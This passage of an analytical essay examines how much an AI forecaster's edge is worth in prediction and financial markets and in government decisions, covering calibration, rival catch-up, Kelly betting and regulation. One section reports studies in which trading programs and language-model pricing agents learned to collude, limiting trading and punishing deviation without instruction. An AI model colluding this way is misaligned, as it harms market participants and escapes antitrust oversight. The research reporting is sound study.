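The calculation fails if the AI is overconfident. If the market price were 50%, an AI that doubled each disagreement with it, saying 78% and 22% where 64% and 36% were right, would average 58% on events that happen. That would double its apparent lead over the price, but its Brier score would be 0.25, no better than the price's. The average forecast on events that happen, called the linear score, rewards exaggeration, so it shouldn't be accepted as evidence without checking calibration.

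The formula uses the ordinary mean. If Alexander's 54% is instead a geometric mean, which converting from logarithmic scores would naturally produce, the typical disagreement would have to be about 19 points.

Bridgewater's blend of AI forecasts and market prices beat the price alone by 0.005 on the Brier score. If both the price and the blend were calibrated, they typically differed by about 7 percentage points. The blend cut the price's Brier score by 4.5%, while the market anchor would cut it by 8% and the chess anchor by 24%. Even the market anchor, the lowest, would require nearly double the best published improvement on liquid markets. No public record shows an AI reaching that target, though it isn't absurd.

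A lead that large would be easy to confirm. If the AI's forecasts on independent questions priced at 50% typically differed from that price by 14 points, its advantage would be two standard errors above zero after about 180 questions. With the chess anchor, about 50 questions would be enough. A company that claims a lead of this size but can't show it after several hundred questions probably doesn't have it.

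These figures all assume that the price stays where human traders set it. A trader whose calibrated AI gives an event a 64% chance expects to make 14 cents on each 50-cent contract, and would keep buying until the price rose. Trading on a lead over the market therefore shrinks that lead, even before any rival catches up.

### How quickly rivals catch up

Alexander estimated in November 2026 that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind the specialised forecasters. Astral Codex Ten puts progress at 0.9 Metaculus points a month, so six months is worth about 5 points. The gap between first and tenth place in FutureEval's spring season was also equivalent to roughly six months of progress, though the scoring scales differ a little. Metaculus could not clearly separate any of those ten from the others, and hobbyists had built seven of them.

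Hobbyists can compete partly because everyone rents the same models. The ten best-performing outside developers who answered Metaculus' spring survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later version of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, and nine used GPT-5.4. Good methods are also easy to get. The best open-source bot, nostreambot, came 11th out of 173, and its developer also published an explanation of how its parts fit together. A newcomer could copy it and start at about that level.

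A secret method might still give a lasting lead, and Metaculus' surveys of bot makers offer a rough way to look for one. If the scaffolding choices that distinguished the better bots in autumn 2025 gave a lasting advantage, they should also have distinguished the better bots the following spring. Metaculus repeated the survey that spring and calculated correlations for up to 42 bots that had each forecast at least 100 questions.

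| Practice | Correlation with score, autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Capping extreme forecasts | 0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | 0.38 (prize winners only) | 0.02 |
| More hours of development | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The two surveys measured performance differently, so small changes between them mean little. But the practices that looked best in autumn had almost no relationship with performance in spring. With about 42 bots, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.30 to be significant at the 5% level, and one or two of the 33 features Metaculus tested in spring would be expected to pass that threshold by chance. Four features passed it, and the strongest was use of GPT-5.4, at 0.42. None remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

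The autumn winners' habits may have spread until they no longer set anyone apart, or they may never have mattered much. Either way, an owner can't expect a prompt or workflow to protect a lead for long. Higher spending and larger teams didn't help much either. Performance had a correlation of 0.17 with cost per question and 0.02 with team size.

These surveys probably miss the systems that matter most for this question. The spring prize pool was $50,000, and a company making millions from its forecaster has little reason to enter its best version or describe it honestly in a questionnaire.

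### What happened to published stock-market strategies

The stock market provides a longer record of what happens when others learn a profitable method. In 2016 the finance researchers David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 company characteristics that academic papers had reported as predictors of US share returns. Returns from trading on them were 26% lower than in the original data after the period each paper had studied but before publication, and 58% lower after publication.

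McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% fall in returns before publication as an upper limit on how much of the original result was luck or overfitting. They attribute the further fall of 32 percentage points after publication to investors who read the papers and traded on them. A strategy that earned 10% a year in the original data would have earned 7.4% between the end of that data and publication, and 4.2% afterwards. Returns fell less in shares that were hard to trade or risky to hold.

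So public knowledge reduced these advantages but didn't eliminate them. An AI forecaster's advantage may shrink faster, because rivals can find it without reading a paper. If a new model can be used to find that markets react too slowly to provincial court rulings, everyone who rents that model may find this out in the same week. The advantages that last longest will probably be in small or awkward markets, where few people can make much money from them.

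### What could keep a lead alive

An owner could keep a lead for years even if rivals match each version within months. Suppose an AI company always uses its newest model internally for six months before releasing it. At the current pace, it would stay about 5 points ahead of everyone using its public models for as long as progress continues. Holding a model back is the easiest way for a company to renew its lead, because outsiders can't copy a model without access to it. One of Alexander's reviewers suggests that AI companies already make strategic decisions on advice from unreleased models, but Alexander says the reviewer has "minimal inside information", so this is closer to rumour than evidence.

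A ceiling would shrink even this kind of lead. Suppose the best AI scores 30 on Alexander's scale and is improving by 0.9 points a month, but its monthly gain shrinks in proportion to the distance left to the ceiling. A rival six months behind starts about 6 points back. After three years, the difference is under 2 points if the ceiling is 56 and about 3 if it is 85. The rival is still six months behind, but six months of progress now adds less accuracy. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, no owner can keep a large lead over other owners who have good AI.

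Computing power already improves forecasts. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much reasoning the model did, and the bot that reasoned more won in all eight. With GPT-5.1, it scored 11.3 points against 4.6, a gap equal to more than seven months of progress. But anyone can currently buy that extra reasoning. Astral Codex Ten describes a forecast by FutureSearch's system that read 212 sources, took five minutes and cost $8. Computing power would protect a lead only if accuracy kept improving as spending rose to hundreds or thousands of dollars per question.

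A private record of past forecasts is harder to buy, because a newcomer has to wait for questions to resolve. A company that has logged 10,000 forecasts with their reasoning can find and correct systematic errors, or train a model on the outcomes. Mantic trained an open-weight model from OpenAI on resolved questions and raised its score in a backtest from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Rivals can do the same with public questions from Metaculus and the prediction markets, so a private record is most valuable on subjects those sites rarely cover, such as permits and supplier deadlines. The record also loses value as new general models overtake the model trained on it.

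Capital helps an early winner pay for all of this, but keeping its trades secret is harder than it looks. Rivals can follow a successful account in Polymarket's public records unless the owner spreads trades across many accounts. Even on a private exchange, a large order moves the price and reveals that somebody thinks the price is wrong.

### When analysis becomes cheap

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that market prices can't fully reflect information that costs money to obtain. If they did, nobody could earn back the cost of research by trading on it, so people would stop doing research. Prices would then contain no research, and the first person to start again would profit. The market settles in between, with prices wrong by just enough to pay for the research. In their model,

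(uncertainty given the price alone)/(uncertainty given the research) = e^(2ac),

where uncertainty is the variance of what the asset will pay, c is the cost of the research and a measures traders' aversion to risk. As c falls towards zero, the ratio falls to 1, and someone who sees only the price knows nearly as much as someone who did the research.

A simple example shows how cheap AI research could affect the errors left in market prices. Suppose buying 200 contracts in a small prediction market moves the price by 1 cent. A trader who corrects an error of d cents buys 200d contracts and makes an average of d/2 cents on each, for a total profit of 100d² cents, or d² dollars. Research that costs c dollars per market is worth doing if the average of d² across similar markets is greater than c, so the typical error that survives is about √c cents.

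| Cost of analysing one question | Typical pricing error that survives |
|---|---|
| $2,000, for a team of superforecasters | 45 cents |
| $8, for the FutureSearch forecast | 2.8 cents |
| $1.40, for a prize-winning bot | 1.2 cents |

If prices were typically wrong by 14 cents, as the market anchor implies, correcting one of these markets would earn about $200. No one would hire human superforecasters for that, but it is 25 times the $8 cost of an AI forecast. This fits the Preseen founder's account of finding easy profits on Kalshi and then facing rivals with similar systems. The calculation assumes that the AI can find the error, that one trader gets all the profit and that trading is free. In fact, Kalshi charges almost 2 cents a contract when the price is near 50 cents, so once analysis is this cheap, fees may matter more than research costs in determining which errors traders leave uncorrected.

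Even if analysis is cheap, gathering facts still costs money, because someone has to commission the poll, visit the port or obtain the court file. Missing information was the main weakness of the models in Tao and colleagues' test. If anyone can buy a good analysis of public information for $8, market prices should come to reflect it. The remaining profit would go to people who have something that is still expensive for others to get, such as unusual data or a better model than the ones for sale.

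### A lead over humans and a lead over other owners

Even if AI forecasters became far better than any human, they would concentrate power among people only if some owners had better systems than others. If a hundred companies, several governments and thousands of hobbyists had equally good systems, human forecasters would lose work and prices would become more accurate, but no owner would know more than the others.

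The market example also shows how different the two leads can be. Suppose the forecasts of owner A's AI typically differ from human-set prices by 14 points, a variance of 0.02. Owner B's slightly weaker AI has no information that A's lacks, but its forecasts capture 90% of that variance. If B trades first and moves prices to its AI's forecasts, the typical difference between A's forecasts and the market falls to about 4.5 points, a variance of 0.002.

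| | A against human-set prices | A against prices set by B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical disagreement | 14 points | 4.5 points |
| Brier advantage | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| Profit per small market, before costs | $200 | $20 |
| Independent questions needed to confirm the lead | about 180 | nearly 2,000 |

A's AI is no less accurate than before, but it earns nine-tenths less profit because one rival is now nearly as accurate. The remaining lead is also much harder for an outsider to confirm.

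Anyone judging a claim that one company's forecaster threatens to concentrate power should therefore compare that forecaster with other AI forecasters, not just with humans or the market price. One way is to repeat the encompassing test, replacing the price with the median forecast of the best publicly available AI systems. If the company's forecasts add nothing to that median, it has no lead worth worrying about. If they do, the evaluator should repeat the test every few months on new questions. An advantage that falls from 0.010 to 0.005 in half a year is probably disappearing, while one that stays at 0.010 through several releases of public models suggests that the company has something its rivals can't buy. If scores vary as much as in the earlier examples, each measurement needs about 400 independent questions, and distinguishing 0.010 from 0.005 within a single period needs about 1,600.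 With fewer, noise will look like a shrinking or growing lead.

The comparison can still miss a lead held by whoever supplies the underlying models. Nine of the ten best-placed outside developers in the spring survey relied on the same OpenAI model. If OpenAI kept a much better model for itself, these developers could all tie with each other and still fall behind it. The case that leads will be short depends on highly capable models staying widely available, as Kapoor and colleagues expect.

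## Working out what an edge would be worth in markets

A forecaster with an edge gets rich by betting repeatedly, and the size of each bet matters almost as much as the forecast. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out the stake that makes a gambler's money grow fastest over a long series of bets. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and a trader knows that the event's true chance is 56%. If she stakes a fraction f of her capital, a win multiplies the capital by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f. Her expected logarithmic growth is

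g(f) = 0.56 ln(1 + f) + 0.44 ln(1 − f).

Growth is highest where 0.56/(1 + f) = 0.44/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.12. For a contract at price m with a true chance of p, the same steps give f = (p − m)/(1 − m). If she stakes 12% of her capital on each bet, her expected log growth is 0.0072 per bet, or about 0.72%. Doubling her money requires total log growth of ln 2, or 0.693, which typically takes about 96 independent bets.

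Her actual results could differ widely from that. After 96 bets, she still has about a one-in-four chance of having less than she started with. If she overestimated the chance at 62%, she would stake 24% and her expected growth would fall to about zero, even though the contract is underpriced. Staking half the Kelly fraction reduces expected growth by only a quarter and roughly halves the swings.

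Growth is roughly proportional to the square of the edge: (p − m)²/(2m(1 − m)). With an edge of 3 points, money doubles in about 385 bets. Alexander's market anchor implies a typical disagreement of 14 points. With an edge that large, money doubles in about 17 bets, and $35 would typically become $2 million after about 280.

### What stops the compounding

Trading costs alone can more than triple the number of bets needed. Kalshi's fee is 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. A trader who accepts an existing offer also pays half the spread (the gap between the best offers to buy and to sell). *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) found a typical spread of about 2 cents on Polymarket for contracts near 50 cents. The table assumes the same spread on Kalshi.

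| Costs included | Price paid | Best stake | Growth per bet | Bets to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 cents | 12% | 0.72% | 96 |
| Fee | 51.75 cents | 8.8% | 0.36% | 191 |
| Fee and half the spread | 52.75 cents | 6.9% | 0.21% | 326 |

She could avoid the spread by posting her own offers and waiting, as the successful traders in Akey and colleagues' data tended to do. But other traders may accept her offers just after news has made them a bad deal for her.

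The bets also have to be independent. A trader who finds the same 6-point edge in eight Senate races and stakes 12% of her capital on each has bet 96% of it on one night. If the races are bound to go the same way, they amount to one bet, and she has a 44% chance of losing nearly everything. She should then stake 12% in total, or 1.5% on each race.

Questions that take years to resolve also tie up money. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives the example of a 50-cent contract that a trader thinks is worth 60 cents. Her expected gain is 10 cents whether the contract settles tomorrow or in five years. Over five years that is 3.7% a year, less than a 4% bond would pay. Kalshi and Polymarket now pay interest on open positions, which reduces this problem.

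Market depth is a harder limit. In the small market of the earlier example, where buying 200 contracts moves the price by 1 cent, correcting a 6-point error is worth $36 to her. She would buy 1,200 contracts at an average of 53 cents, spending $636. Once her account passes about $5,300, 12% of it is more than she can profitably bet in this market. After that, she can increase her profit only by finding more such markets, and she would need about 28,000 of them to make $1 million.

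Rivals can remove most of what is left. If another AI has already moved the price to 54 cents, her edge is 2 points, and Kalshi's fee takes nearly all of it.

### Why the Kalshi gain wouldn't repeat

The Preseen founder told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat his run. A second run at the same rate would have turned his $2 million into more than $100 billion. By the Kelly formula alone, that would take about 1,500 more bets with a 6-point edge, and the last of those bets would each need a stake of more than $10 billion. Polymarket's market on the winner of the US presidential election recorded only about $3.7 billion in total trading, according to *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026).

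The original $2 million would be easier to earn in these markets. Astral Codex Ten says a trader can put in only a few thousand dollars before correcting a typical mispricing. Suppose $3,000 moves a price from 50 cents to its true value of 64. The trader pays 57 cents on average and expects to make about $370. Earning $2 million at that rate would take about 5,400 markets, or 180 a week for seven months, which a bot could manage.

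Other reported profits are similar or smaller. A full-time trader told NPR that he had made $100,000 in a month, working about 100 hours a week (Michigan Public's *They quit their day jobs to bet on current events* (2026)). A bot made nearly $150,000 over 8,894 trades, or about $17 each, without forecasting anything. It bought "yes" and "no" together whenever their prices briefly added up to less than $1. The five-minute crypto markets it traded typically had $5,000 to $15,000 on offer on each side (cryptonewz, 2026).

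An evaluator can check any claim about prediction-market wealth the same way, by multiplying the number of markets by the money placed in each and the average return after costs. Someone who projects billions from these markets has probably compounded a return without checking that anyone would take the other side of the trades.

### Larger markets with better prices

Currency, bond and stock markets can absorb far larger sums than prediction markets. Currency trading came to $9.6 trillion a day in the Bank for International Settlements' 2025 survey. Trading also costs less. Dubach puts half the spread at about 2% of the price for a Polymarket contract near 50 cents, against less than 0.1% for heavily traded US shares.

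But a forecast about an event is worth less per dollar there. Suppose a currency will fall 5% if a government loses an election and rise 5% if it wins, and traders rate the two outcomes as equally likely. Someone who knows the chance of a loss is 56% can bet against the currency and expect to make 0.6%, compared with 12% on a 50-cent election contract. On a $100 million position, that is still an expected profit of $600,000. To match the Kelly growth from the contract, she would have to borrow enough to hold a position 2.4 times her capital. She would also need to be right about how the currency reacts.

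Financial firms make up for small edges by placing many bets. A formula that the investment researcher Richard Grinold published in 1989 gives the ratio of a portfolio's excess return to its volatility as roughly

skill × √(number of independent bets a year),

where skill is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. A trader who is right 51% of the time on equal-sized bets has a skill of 0.02. With 2,500 bets a year the ratio is 1, so a $10 billion portfolio with 10% volatility would earn about $1 billion a year above its benchmark. With 100 bets the ratio is 0.2, and the edge would be hard to distinguish from luck for decades.

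The hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies has held an edge like this for a long time. According to Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 history of the firm, its Medallion fund returned about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, for more than $100 billion in trading profits. An executive said it was right 50.75% of the time. Even Medallion ran into limits, and the firm paid out profits instead of letting the fund grow far beyond $10 billion. Medallion's record is evidence that a private edge can make its owners very rich, but because its methods relied on patterns in market data, it isn't evidence that an AI could get such an edge from reading the news.

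Trading firms reveal little about how they use language models. Bridgewater made the most detailed disclosure in 2025, when it published its AIA Forecaster, but this covers a research system's accuracy, not the fund's trades. Astral Codex Ten notes that Jane Street, a large trading firm, is building its own data centre, which could serve many purposes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has approved an AI-driven order type at Nasdaq, but it uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, not a language model. These examples don't show how much trading language models now direct.

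### Better prices, and who pays for them

Each profitable correction moves a price closer to the true probability, so competing AI traders should make prices more accurate. The Bank of England said in its April 2025 *Financial Stability in Focus* that AI could make markets more efficient. The best direct evidence is still Bridgewater's blend, which was slightly more accurate than the market price. If someone had traded on the AI's forecasts until the gap closed, prices might have become more accurate by about the same amount.

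In prediction markets, one trader's profit before fees is another's loss, and amateurs are the most likely to lose. A simplified version of the economists Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom's 1985 model shows how these losses could drive them out. Suppose 100 people each trade one contract that everyone else values at 50 cents. Twenty of them have an AI that can determine whether the contract's true chance of paying out is 56% or 44%, and the other 80 buy or sell at random. A market maker who can't tell the two groups apart has to set a spread wide enough to break even.

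| Amateurs trading | Offers to buy and sell | Average loss per amateur | Total profit of the 20 AI users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 48.8 and 51.2 cents | 1.2 cents | 96 cents |
| 40 | 48 and 52 cents | 2 cents | 80 cents |
| 0 | 44 and 56 cents | none | none |

When half the amateurs leave, trading gets more expensive for the rest, so they have a reason to leave too. If all of them go, the AI users have nobody left to profit from. Owners of good forecasters therefore depend on people who trade for reasons other than profit, such as entertainment or insurance.

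There is no good evidence yet that AI traders are driving amateurs away. Most Polymarket users in Akey and colleagues' data had lost money anyway, and many gamblers keep betting at poor odds. Astral Codex Ten predicts that bots will end up competing with each other for sports fans' money, and advises readers not to trade against the bots.

### When many traders share a model

A crowd of AI traders is less useful if they all make the same mistake. Suppose 100 traders each have a typical error of 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, their average has a typical error of 1 point. If any two traders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average has a typical error of 7.1 points, and adding more traders barely reduces it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) makes this argument about traders that run the same underlying model. A market of individually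 naive traders can work well if their errors are independent, but may not if the traders make the same errors. This risk is realistic because most of the best-placed developers in Metaculus' spring survey relied on the same model.

Shared errors are more dangerous in stock and bond markets than in prediction markets. A prediction contract eventually pays $1 or nothing, which corrects the price, and its buyers usually pay in full. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares may have to sell when prices fall, which pushes prices down further. In August 2007, many computer-driven share funds lost heavily within a few days. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo concluded that the funds probably held similar positions and that selling by one large fund had led the others to sell.

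The Bank of England has made this one of its main worries about AI. In June 2026 its deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that trading agents could cause a "market meltdown" by all reacting the same way to the same signal (The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, 2026). The Bank was already simulating herding during sell-offs, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Its Financial Policy Committee returned to the subject in November (Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

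The evidence for these warnings is thin. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of language-model trading agents, finds that most evidence on herding and collusion comes from simulated markets. A useful test would give the leading systems the same surprising news and measure how often they choose the same trade. If systems built on different models agree nearly as often as systems built on the same one, requiring firms to use a variety of models wouldn't reduce herding much.

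### Can trading algorithms collude by themselves?

Programs can also end up sharing profits without any instruction to do so. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated two programs that both receive private information about an asset's value and learn by trial and error how much to trade, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Large orders move the price towards the true value and eliminate the profit, so both programs earn more if both limit their trading. Competition normally prevents this restraint, because each program could earn even more by trading heavily while the other holds back.

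In a market with little random trading, the programs earned about 10% more profit than they would have under competition, which was three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. They had learned a form of punishment in which both traded aggressively for about two periods after an unusually large price move, which lowered profits for both. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' inputs, the extra profit vanished.

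With a lot of random trading, the programs still earned extra profit, but for a different reason. After a few unlucky losses, they learned to avoid large orders and rarely tried them again. When the researchers forced one program to trade more, it made money and the other didn't respond. With either mechanism, markets became less liquid and prices less accurate, whereas better forecasting should do the opposite.

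Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and these programs have none. The objection is strongest where the programs only learned to trade timidly. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested directly whether traders punish a rival for deviating. They copied a running market, made one trader in the copy deviate from its usual strategy for one period, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. In the study's main trading market, simple learning programs didn't respond at all, so they weren't enforcing a cartel. GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level.

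Tran and Yu's result makes collusion between language models in trading look less likely than results from simple programs suggest. It doesn't refute Dou and colleagues, who found punishment only in markets with many investors who ignore short-term news, because Tran and Yu's market has no such investors.

Experiments where language models set prices give more cause for concern, but the collusion they find is fragile. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports prices 22% above the competitive level with two agents and 3% above with five. Pairing a language model with a simpler learning program stopped the coordination. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) reports that sellers in simulated auctions colluded more when they could message each other.

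Learning time is another obstacle. Dou and colleagues' programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion trading periods to settle. At one period a second, around the clock, that would take between about eight months and 1,600 years. A firm can train its program faster in a simulator, but its real rivals will keep changing. The risk is therefore higher among a few fast-trading firms with stable software than among forecasters betting on elections.

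### What the rules cover

Neither US nor EU law stops anyone from profiting from better analysis of public information. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation states that research based on public data should not, as such, count as inside information. An AI forecaster's owner could therefore lawfully make a fortune, and insider-trading rules would matter only if the system had access to non-public information.

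Rules on automated trading mostly deal with malfunctions and manipulation. EU firms that trade by algorithm must test their systems, notify regulators and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. In the US, the SEC requires brokers with direct market access to have controls that block orders above preset limits. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which supervises Kalshi, bans manipulation. The EU's AI Act lists credit scoring and some insurance pricing as high-risk uses, but not trading.

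Existing law does not clearly cover collusion without an agreement. Dou and colleagues point out that antitrust enforcement relies on evidence of communication or shared intent, and their programs had neither. US manipulation rules also generally require intent or recklessness. EU rules can cover misleading trades without proof of intent, but a trader who only trades less may not mislead anyone.

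Herding is also hard to regulate firm by firm, because each firm's trades can be sensible on their own. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) proposes 12 practices for firms using AI, but the board's decisions aren't binding. According to Euronext, Breeden has said relying on a human to approve every action by an AI agent is "unlikely to be realistic". Supervisors could instead ask firms which base models their trading systems use and run the same stress scenario through all of them.

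### The price as a shared forecast

Astral Codex Ten offers a more hopeful view, in which competition between AI traders produces a public forecast that no single owner controls. If two companies' systems disagree about a policy, people could look at the market price instead of choosing a company to trust. Cheap AI analysis would also let hundreds of agents bet on questions now too obscure to attract traders.

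The Kelly rule gives this idea a precise form. At price m, a Kelly trader with capital w and forecast p buys

w(p − m)/(m(1 − m))

contracts, where a negative number means betting against the event. Purchases and sales must balance, so the price settles at the average of all the forecasts, weighted by each trader's capital. If the event happens, each trader's capital changes by a factor of p/m. Money therefore moves towards the more accurate forecasters, and later prices give their forecasts more weight.

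Suppose ten owners have $1 million each. Nine of their systems give an event a 50% chance, while the tenth, which is better, gives it 60%. The price will be 51 cents. If the tenth owner's capital grows to $9 million while the others stay at $1 million, the same forecasts produce a price of 55 cents. The price is now halfway between the tenth system's forecast and the others', and anyone can see it for free. The owner's edge on each contract has fallen from 9 points to 5.

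But one owner could also come to dominate the shared forecast. The tenth owner now has half the money and so half the weight in the price. If its capital kept growing, the price would approach its own forecast. Its trading profits would shrink, but the public would be relying on one company's system, perhaps without knowing it. Other traders could profit by correcting that company's mistakes only if they had enough capital and their systems didn't make the same mistakes.

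The shared forecast would also be weakest on distant questions. Maresca simulated markets with language-model traders and found that they put 75% of their wealth into contracts that settled in four days, but 17% into contracts that settled in two years. Paying interest raised the two-year share to 62%. Without interest or a subsidy, a market on the effects of a policy in 2036 might attract too little money for its price to be informative, even if many AI forecasters could analyse the question.

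## Working out what an edge would be worth in politics and government

A trader can profit whenever her forecast differs enough from the price, but a government or campaign gains from a better forecast only if the forecast changes its decision. Decision theorists call this gain the value of information, which is the expected result of deciding with the forecast minus the expected result of deciding without it.

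Suppose that acting wins one unit if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't, while doing nothing costs nothing. If the event's chance is p, acting is worth 2p − 1 on average, so it makes sense only when p is above 50%. Someone who knows only that such events happen half the time expects zero either way. With a calibrated forecaster, she can act in the promising cases and skip the others. If the forecasts follow a normal curve around 50% with standard deviation s, her gain per decision is

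2 × s × 0.40,

where 0.40 is a constant of the normal curve. With a typical disagreement of 14 points, which Alexander's market anchor implies, the gain is about 0.11 units.

The same forecaster adds almost nothing when one option is already clearly better, because its forecasts rarely change the choice.

| Chance of the event before the forecast | Decisions the forecast changes | Value per decision |
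|---|---|---|
| 50% | half | 0.11 |
| 60% | 24% | 0.04 |
| 70% | 8% | 0.01 |
| 80% | under 2% | 0.002 |

The threshold for acting depends on the stakes. If a failure would do four times as much harm as a success would do good, acting makes sense only if success is more than 80% likely, and the forecaster helps most when success already looks about 80% likely.

When an edge shrinks, it loses less of its value for decisions near the threshold than for betting. Halving the typical disagreement to 7 points halves the value of the information for these decisions but cuts a Kelly bettor's growth rate by about three-quarters.

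In *Collaborative Intelligence*, a 2024 memo from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, says that forecasting strategies one percentage point more accurately would be worth tens of billions of dollars, because wars such as those in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions. The arithmetic works when a decision is finely balanced. If a war is equally likely to gain or lose $3 trillion, a forecaster that typically moves the probability of success by one percentage point is worth about $24 billion. If leaders already put the chance of success at 52%, the same forecaster is worth about $0.5 billion. At 60% it is worth practically nothing, because a one-point change won't alter the decision.

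### Campaigns, rivals, offers and protests

A campaign would want to keep its forecasts private, because its opponent loses whatever it gains. Suppose it considers 20 new messages, each equally likely to gain or lose it 0.2 points of the vote. Using forecasts with the 14-point spread to choose among them would add about 0.45 points in total, enough to decide only a very close race. If the opponent rents the same system, the gains roughly cancel. Campaigns can also test messages on random samples of voters, so a forecaster would add less. There is little public evidence that campaigns used AI forecasters in 2025 or 2026, though any that did would have reason to keep it secret.

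A government that wants to exploit a rival's next move should keep its forecast of that move secret, but one that wants to prevent the move may do better to publish. In early 2022 the United States released much of what it knew about Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine. Russia invaded anyway, but the warnings probably helped allies agree on a response. The rival may also be able to buy the same forecaster. It could then test its own plans on the system and choose a move that gets a low probability.

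Diplomats often gain more from a shared forecast than from a private one. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 units, and a war would cost each of them 10. Country A thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, so it won't accept less than 60 units. Country B thinks its own chance is 60%, so it won't give A more than 50, and they can't agree. If both accept a forecast that A has a 55% chance, A will settle for anything above 45 and B will give up to 65, so any deal between those two figures is better for both than war. This only works if both sides trust the forecast, which is easier if neither owns the system.

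An incumbent who fears protests or defections has the most to gain from keeping forecasts secret. If he alone knows that a garrison is likely to change sides next month, he can move it or pay it. If the soldiers and the opposition know too, they may act first. Governments can already buy such tools. In late October 2026, the US intelligence firm Redpoint Advisors launched Rift, which uses local data to assess a country's risk of conflict and protest, according to Intelligence Online's *IA prédictive* (2026). An opposition movement might be able to rent similar software, but it couldn't add police files or phone records. Most of the incumbent's lead would then come from private information, not from a better forecaster.

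The forecasting companies seem willing to serve many customers. Mantic aims to sell forecasts to businesses and governments, according to UKTN's *AI startup that ‘predicts’ world events emerges from stealth with £3m* (2025). The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2025), which advised Cassi on its funding, says that Cassi's platform supports "boards and commanders" and beats unaided human judgement by 50%. That figure is promotional, and unaided human judgement is the wrong baseline for a commander whose opponent also has an AI forecaster.

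### Accurate forecasts that nobody used

US intelligence agencies have already had a source of unusually accurate forecasts, and they made little use of it. In 2010 they opened a prediction market on their classified network, where staff traded for points. About 4,300 people made roughly 190,000 forecasts, and these proved more accurate than the predictions in ordinary intelligence reports. Yet according to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022), one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports ever cited the market. The research agency that ran it couldn't find another office to take it over, and the market's funding ran out in 2020. The Good Judgment Project's forecasts had been more accurate than the market's, but none of the officials interviewed for the paper knew of any attempt to put forecasts like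 these into finished reports.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about what would make such programmes last. Bureaucratic politics came up as an obstacle in 60% of interviews. Analysts who have built careers on their expertise, for example, have little reason to promote a method that gives a junior colleague's forecast the same weight as theirs. Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities came up in 56%, and ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were in 48%. Only 8% raised difficulty of use or a lack of transparency. The sample was small, and many of the interviewees had links to forecasting projects, so the order of the obstacles is more informative than the exact percentages.

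AI forecasters would remove some of these obstacles. Officials would pay far less, and they could ask the exact question they cared about, add confidential documents and get a detailed explanation, as the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute argues in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. That should make forecasts more relevant, which may help with the lack of interest. But most of the interviewees did not complain about cost or missing explanations, and a senior analyst can lose as much status when a program forecasts better as when a crowd does.

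*Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us* points out another problem, which is that leaders ask "should we do X?" while forecasters answer "will Y happen?" To help leaders choose, forecasters would have to predict what would follow from each option, and those predictions are harder to test. FAS recommends involving decision-makers in writing the questions. Harford argues that forecasting exercises are valuable partly because they make experts and decision-makers think through a problem together. Leaders who simply receive a forecast from an AI may miss that benefit.

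In May 2025 RAND (2025) said its own Forecasting Initiative aimed to become the world's leading crowdsourced forecaster on policy questions, but that programme has since closed too. RAND's archive records about 200,000 forecasts from 3,433 people across seven seasons of the initiative and its predecessors, but does not include a reason for the closure. RAND was still publishing on forecasting in May 2026. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposed adding forecasts to the methods that analysts already use, such as scenario planning, without replacing any of them.

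Some influence is probably hidden. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says it has advised senior US national security officials, but he can't share the details. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that intelligence agencies use AI for many purposes, almost entirely in secret. The essay *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* finds very few cases where forecasting led to demonstrably better decisions. A commenter in *Should forecasting receive more or less EA funding?* replies that ministerial teams in Britain and senior officials in the US have used it. Both could be right, because an official can use a forecast without making a better decision.

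Defence ministries are buying AI for work closely related to forecasting. In June 2026 Britain's Ministry of Defence gave notice of a contract for Project Strong, a prototype that combines intelligence on one platform and generates possible courses of action, according to UK Defence Journal's *Britain set to award AI military decision support contract*. Such a system can influence a decision through the options it lists, even if it makes no forecasts.

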